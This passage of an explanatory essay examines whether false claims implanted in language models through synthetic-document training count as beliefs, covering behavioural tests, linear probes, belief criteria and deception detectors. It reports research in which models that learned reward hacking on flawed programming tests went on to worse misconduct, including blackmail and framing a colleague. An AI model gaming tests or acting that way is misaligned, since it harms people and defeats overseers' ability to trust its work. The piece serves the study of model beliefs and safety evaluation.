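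| Uses the claim in indirect reasoning and estimates | Usually | Seldom | Usually |
| Keeps the claim when told to doubt it | Much less often than before | Seldom | Almost as often as before |
| Keeps the claim in a debate | Often gives it up | Seldom | Usually, except for some egregious claims |

Direct editing often changed one consequence of a claim and left the others as they were. The results for the latest events are weaker evidence than they seem. The researchers started from surprising real events, such as the fall of the Syrian government, so even a model with no extra training treated the false versions as likely.

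Plausibility mattered for the other claims too. The researchers measured how much probability the original model gave to the false answer in a two-way multiple-choice question. That probability accounted for nearly 60 per cent of the variation in how well document training worked on most tests. The model's own rating of each claim's plausibility, from 1 to 10, predicted the results less well.

The clearest evidence that repeating a claim differs from using it comes from comparing two sets of training documents. A model trained on 40,000 paraphrases of one description did about as well on direct questions as a model trained on a varied collection, but it used the claim much less in tasks and estimates. Direct questions alone would have shown little difference between the two models.

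### Claims under challenge

A model might use a claim in many contexts and still drop it as soon as someone questions it. To test for this, Slocum and colleagues told each model that its recent training had included something false, and that it should answer according to what it actually believed. They also asked each model to find the errors in a text that relied on the claim, and had Claude argue against the claim for four turns.

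Kansas voters rejected the 2022 amendment. A model whose prompt said they had approved it went along with the prompt at first, but when the researchers told it to say what it actually believed, it answered that the amendment had failed. The model trained on documents still said that the amendment had passed by 52 per cent to 48. The prompt had changed what the prompted model said, but that model could still give the true answer.

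Beliefs should change when the evidence does, though, so resistance to challenge isn't always a sign of belief. The document-trained models often gave up their claims when a web search appeared to return a detailed account of the truth. But the original model gave up true facts roughly as readily when the search result supported the falsehood, so giving way to such evidence doesn't show that a claim was only superficial.

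Slocum and colleagues also told a model to pretend that a false claim was true. It kept up the pretence well on direct questions, but much less well when they asked it to scrutinise its own reasoning. In another test, they described situations in which a wrong answer would do real harm. For the subtle claims and the events before the cutoff, the pretending model kept to the falsehood much less than the document-trained one. Describing harm resembles paying Ruth for a correct answer about unemployment, because both give the speaker a stronger reason not to say something they don't believe. It should work better on models than an imaginary payment, since developers train them to avoid causing harm.

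The implanted claims form in a way that is less like ordinary belief. The researchers put a notice on every document saying that it was synthetic and meant to make language models believe something false. The model easily recognised such documents as untrustworthy when asked about them. Yet training on them implanted all but the egregious claims about as well as training on documents without the notice. A person who learned about Roman concrete from 40,000 articles with that notice at the top ought to doubt what the articles said.

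### The model with two laws of gravity

One of the egregious claims was that gravity follows an inverse cube law. In reality, doubling the distance between two objects cuts the force to a quarter, but the false law would cut it to an eighth. After training on documents about the false law, the model used it to solve physics problems. The claim also affected its estimates of how likely astronomers are to find planets around other stars. But when the researchers asked the model to criticise a text that stated the law, it correctly marked the law as false.

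An investigator who set only the physics problems would have concluded that the model believed the inverse cube law, while one who set only the criticism task would have concluded that it knew the law was false. By Schwitzgebel's conditions, the model only partly has the belief*, because it reasons from the law in some situations and denies it in others. A representationalist might suggest that the model has stored both the false law and the true one, and that the wording of the request determines which it retrieves.

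The criticism task may also have exaggerated the conflict. Its instructions said that the text came from a model with some false beliefs and asked what exactly was wrong. A model told to find an error might pick the law because it was the most prominent claim in the text. The researchers could check this by giving the model the same instructions with a text that states the correct law. If it called that law false too, its first criticism would be poor evidence that it had recognised the error.

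### More time to reason

If a model still has the true answer, longer reasoning might bring it out. Slocum and colleagues trained Qwen3-32B, a model that can reason in writing before it answers, on six of the claims. They then gave it a question and asked it to think for up to 30 steps, to analyse it more and more rigorously, or to imagine spending anything from five seconds to a working day on the question. They also forced it to use an exact number of tokens. Each time, they told it to consider whether its knowledge was reliable and whether anything it knew contradicted the claim.

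None of these methods consistently weakened the false claims. One of Qwen's answers about cakes described baking at 350°F as common advice but still concluded in favour of 450°F. Qwen switched between the true and false claims partway through its reasoning in at most 10 per cent of cases, usually towards the truth when the false claim was egregious and towards the falsehood when it was more plausible.

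This is good evidence that Qwen wasn't concealing an answer it could easily have worked out, but weaker evidence that the claims would survive serious examination. The model mostly repeated itself after about 1,200 tokens, and the researchers suspect that its training had never rewarded it for questioning its firm beliefs. A later model rewarded for doing so might find the contradictions Qwen missed.

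### Linear probes

Researchers can also look for signs of belief in a model's internal activity, which is a long list of numbers at each stage of processing. A linear probe is a simple classifier that learns to sort these lists into two groups, such as those that arise from true statements and those that arise from false ones. If the numbers are x₁, x₂ and so on, the probe calculates

P(true) = 1/(1 + e^−(b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …)),

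where training sets b and the weights w. With two numbers, 2 and −1, weights of 1.5 and 1, and b at zero, the sum is 2 and the probe gives a probability of 0.88 that the statement is true. A real probe does the same with thousands of numbers. It never sees the statement itself, so using one is rather like guessing from a brain scan whether someone accepts what she is reading.

Slocum and colleagues trained a probe on 200 ordinary true and false statements, such as that an airline is a company or that it is a plant, and then applied it to the implanted claims. The probe mostly classified the falsehoods as true and the facts they replaced as false, except for the most egregious falsehoods. But it did so for the prompted models as well as the document-trained ones, and the prompted models dropped many of their claims when challenged. Someone who relied on this probe alone would have thought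 the prompted models held beliefs that they didn't hold firmly. The probe may have been detecting what counted as true in that conversation.

The researchers then designed a stricter probe. They implanted 20 false claims and 20 true ones in a smaller Llama model and added 20 topics they had not trained it on. They trained the probe on 59 of these 60 topics and tested it on the one left out, repeating this for each topic. Including implanted truths stopped the probe from succeeding just by recognising recent training. The probe now identified most of the implanted falsehoods as false. It missed all of the document-trained claims about events after the cutoff and three of the five about events before it.

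Even this doesn't prove that the model disbelieved the claims the probe flagged. The synthetic documents used words like "surprising" far more often than ordinary web pages do, and the probe seems to have relied partly on activity associated with normality. It also relied partly on activity associated with hypothetical scenarios, which is stronger evidence of disbelief, because a model that treated a claim as hypothetical wouldn't quite believe it. A claim that a linear probe misses may also still differ from real knowledge inside the model, in a way that a more complicated classifier might detect.

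Another weakness of probes is that they learn from examples people have labelled true or false, so they may detect something that merely accompanies truth, such as how familiar a statement is. In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) examined two early methods of this kind and found that they failed to generalise in very basic ways.

Implanted falsehoods help show what a probe detects, because most true statements in a test are also familiar to the model and believed by it. If a probe classifies the claim about cakes differently after training, it isn't simply tracking the truth, which hasn't changed. But training on 40,000 documents also makes a claim familiar, so the probe could be detecting familiarity instead of belief. Testing the probe on a model trained only to pretend could help distinguish the two. Slocum and colleagues trained a model on conversations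 in which it had to pretend a claim was true, and it went back to the truth once they removed the instruction. If a probe still classified the claim as true in that model, it would probably be detecting familiarity.

### Four criteria for a belief inside a model

In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) propose four criteria for treating something inside a model as a belief: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. A representation can meet each criterion to a greater or lesser degree. In *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, Mendozza and Søgaard (2026) applied all four using linear probes.

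Accuracy requires the representation to be mostly right about things we would expect the model to know. It can be wrong about cakes, but if it got half the world's capitals wrong, there would be little reason to think it tracked truth. Mendozza and Søgaard found that large models were strongly sensitive to truth.

The representation must also be coherent. For instance, the probabilities it gives to a claim and its denial must add up to 1. Coherence was only moderate across the models, which weakens the case for belief but does not defeat it, since people's credences are often inconsistent too.

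Uniformity means the model represents truth the same way across subjects. A probe that worked for cities but not for cooking might have detected whether a city is well known instead of whether a statement is true. Mendozza and Søgaard found a consistent pattern across subjects when they trained their probes on varied data. Their evidence would have been stronger if a probe trained on only one subject had worked on all the others.

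The last criterion, use, matters most for explaining behaviour. It is met when information inside a model affects its outputs, whereas the sufficiency test used with medical decisions detects information that a model's reports leave out. A model might contain information about whether a statement is true but not use it when choosing what to write. A probe could then read that information perfectly without finding a belief. Mendozza and Søgaard shifted the models' activity in the direction their probes associated with truth, and this reliably changed what the models did.

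That is much better evidence than a successful probe alone, though the shift might have changed something else, such as how readily the model agrees. A more specific test would be to shift the activity for the claim about cakes and see whether the model then wrote a different temperature into the oven code. Mendozza and Søgaard conclude that their results support attributing beliefs to models on some standard philosophical accounts, including a minimal form of functionalism, the view that a mental state is whatever plays the right causal role.

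### Models that pass and still behave differently

In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) tested whether an implanted belief affects what a model learns later. They studied reward hacking, which means exploiting a flaw in how a task is scored. Models that learn to do this can start behaving badly in unrelated situations. Earlier researchers had prevented this spread by saying in the training prompt that reward hacking was acceptable, presumably because the model then doesn't learn it as a kind of wrongdoing.

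Jose and Stastny tried to do the same with a belief. They trained Llama 3.3 70B on about 56,000 documents that presented reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find flaws. The model then did well on tests adapted from those of Slocum and colleagues. It approved of reward hacking when asked, applied this view in related tasks, defended it in debates, and judged its own hacks more favourably. They then trained it on 103 programming problems with incorrect tests that it could pass by cheating.

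The model behaved worse than one that had learned to cheat without reading the documents. On a combined measure of misconduct, which included blackmail and framing a colleague, its four training runs scored between 0.37 and 0.55, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for the five runs without the documents. Telling the original model in the prompt that hacking was acceptable kept its scores close to those of models that never cheated.

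The document-trained model also learned to cheat sooner, which may have contributed to the difference. Document training can still influence later learning. When other documents linked reward hacking to particular ethical views previously unrelated to it, models that learned to hack adopted those views. Jose and Stastny conclude that document training can create a new association but does not easily override an old one.

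Their title suggests that the model never really believed reward hacking was acceptable. It may instead have believed this, while an older association between cheating and bad character still shaped what it learned. Gendler's visitor who trembles on the glass walkway similarly has an association that her belief doesn't remove. The belief was also a moral one, whereas Slocum and colleagues had tested only factual claims. Either way, the standard tests failed to predict something important about how the model would develop.

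A model can also pass because researchers have trained it on the test. In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) trained one model, based on Qwen3-8B, to accept any claim in a marked part of its prompt. They counted a response as showing belief only if the model acted on the claim without citing the prompt as its source. On simple questions about claims not used in training, the share of responses showing belief rose from 9 per cent for the original model to 65 per cent after training on 100 claims and 86 per cent after training on 10,000. The trained model was less resistant to persistent questioning than models trained on a single claim.

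Citing a source is an unreliable sign of disbelief, since someone who says a train leaves at six according to the timetable usually believes it. Sutradhar and Roger therefore also used a tool that translates the model's internal activity partway through an answer into words. When the original model processed text that relied on a false claim, words such as "false" and "mistaken" appeared often. In the trained model, they appeared no more often than they did for true claims.

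In a further stage, they rewarded the model for using the claim and never mentioning the prompt, even in its written reasoning. This raised its scores on several tests but, as they acknowledge, made those scores harder to trust. A model could earn the reward by believing the claim or by learning not to say where the claim came from.

### Beliefs that nobody implanted

Investigators mostly want to know about beliefs that nobody intended a model to acquire. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) argues that checking whether a belief has been implanted takes essentially the same techniques as checking any other belief. It suggests that how much a belief varies with context probably depends more on its subject than on its origin. If so, the main lessons from implanted beliefs should also apply to unintended ones. An investigator who suspects that a model holds some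 belief should look for it in tasks that don't mention it, challenge it, and compare the model with one that is pretending to hold it.

The success rates are less likely to carry over. Suppose a combination of tests detects 90 per cent of real beliefs and wrongly reports a belief in 10 per cent of the cases where there is none. If an investigator tests 100 suspicions and only five are correct, she will find four or five real beliefs and get nine or ten false alarms, so about a third of her positive results will be right. The suspected belief is much more likely to be present when researchers have trained the model on 40,000 documents to instil it.

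Implanted claims may also be unusually easy to find. The documents repeat them consistently, whereas a model learns most things from texts that disagree, mention them in passing or never state them. When asked whether they had any surprising beliefs, the document-trained models often named the implanted claim. A model with Juliet's bias might have no such claim to name, because it could have learned the bias from thousands of slightly harsher comments on some students' work without ever reading that those students were less able.

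How a model learns something seems to affect whether it shows in the model's behaviour or only in its answers to direct questions. *Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning* describes models trained on synthetic documents about factory farming, the gig economy and excessive medical diagnosis. The training changed the attitudes they expressed when researchers asked about these subjects directly, but not their behaviour in related tasks. Training on politically slanted conversations did affect how models behaved in a later task that tested for gender bias.

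Researchers could study a bias like Juliet's more directly by training a model on graded essays in which students with certain names receive slightly lower marks for equally good work. No document would state the bias, but the researchers would know it was in the data and how large it was. They could ask the model about the students' ability, have it grade new essays, measure its surprisal at excellent ones and train a probe on its activity. If the model graded unfairly but the questions and the probe revealed no bias, investigators would have good reason not to treat a clean result from those two tests as evidence that an ordinary model is fair.
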